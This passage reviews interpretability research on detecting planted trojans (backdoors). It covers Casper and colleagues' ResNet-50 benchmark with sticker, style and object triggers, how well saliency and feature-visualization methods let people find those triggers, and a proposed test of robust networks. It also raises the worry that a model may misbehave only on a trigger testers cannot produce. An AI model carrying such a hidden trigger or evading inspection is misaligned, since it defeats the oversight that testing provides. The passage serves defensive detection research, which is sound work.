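Räuker and colleagues recommend treating every interpretation as a hypothesis. An inspector should use it to predict something about the model's behaviour, check the prediction, and trust the interpretation only for the kind of data used in the check. This is a problem for safety work because a model that behaves well in training might misbehave later only when it receives a signal that testers can't produce, such as the factors of a very large number. Inspectors can check their interpretation of such a model on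 ordinary inputs, but not on the input that triggers the misbehaviour.

Even so, clearer pictures could help if they lead to more correct predictions. Testing this requires models with faults known to the experimenters but not to the inspectors.

### A test with planted trojans

Casper and colleagues built a benchmark of this kind. They put 12 trojans, or backdoors, into a ResNet-50 by training it for two more passes through ImageNet with a small share of the examples altered. This lowered its accuracy on clean images by 2.9 percentage points.

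| Trigger | Examples | Altered images per trojan | How often the trojan worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sticker in the picture | Smiley face, clownfish | 1 in 3,000 | 92.0% to 98.0% |
| The style of the whole picture | Jaguar fur, wood grain | 1 in 3,000 | 82.0% to 100% |
| An object already in the photograph | Fork, sandwich | 1 in 1,500 | 30.8% to 42.8% |

The first test applied 16 saliency methods to images that contained a sticker, which gave the methods a large advantage because a real inspector wouldn't have such images. Most still struggled to locate the sticker better than a simple edge detector did.

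They then tested nine methods that synthesize or assemble images without needing examples of the trigger. For each method, 100 people looked at the results and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No method helped people succeed more than half the time on average, and none worked for the style trojans. Feature visualization with a common way of encoding the image, as a sum of waves, showed no convincing success. A version that generates the image with a small network was among the best. So were methods based on adversarial patches, which optimize a patch to cause the wrong output across many images. (Some of these are called robust adversaries, but the word refers to the patches and not to an adversarially trained network.)

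Visualizing ten hidden units associated with the wrong label worked less well than visualizing the output for that label. Casper and colleagues suggest that several units together usually represent a trigger, and that many of the pictures showed features unrelated to it. This is a concern for the inspection proposal, because much of its appeal comes from clearer pictures of single units.

The benchmark used ordinary networks, but its design could also test the proposal directly. Researchers could plant the same trojans in a standard and a robust ResNet-50, run the same tools on both, and ask separate groups of people to identify the triggers. Feature visualization is the natural place to look for a difference, because it improved most on robust networks and had a lot of room to improve in the benchmark.

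For a fair comparison, the trojans would have to work equally often in both networks, since a stronger link is probably easier to find. Planting them by ordinary training might undo some of the robustness, so adversarial training should continue while the robust network learns them. Saliency scores should be compared with the edge detector, because a robust network's gradients tend to follow edges anyway. With 100 people per group, the standard error for one trojan is up to 5 percentage points, so a difference on a single trojan would have to be about 14 points to be clear. Adding a less accurate standard network to the comparison would show whether any benefit came from robustness or just from simpler features.

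Success at finding planted trojans would still be limited evidence about finding real faults. Casper and colleagues note that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, which may make them easier to find than the mistakes a model learns by itself. They also call for similar tests on language models. In those tests, latent adversarial training might remove the planted behaviour, so experimenters would have to confirm that the trigger still works before asking anyone to look for it.
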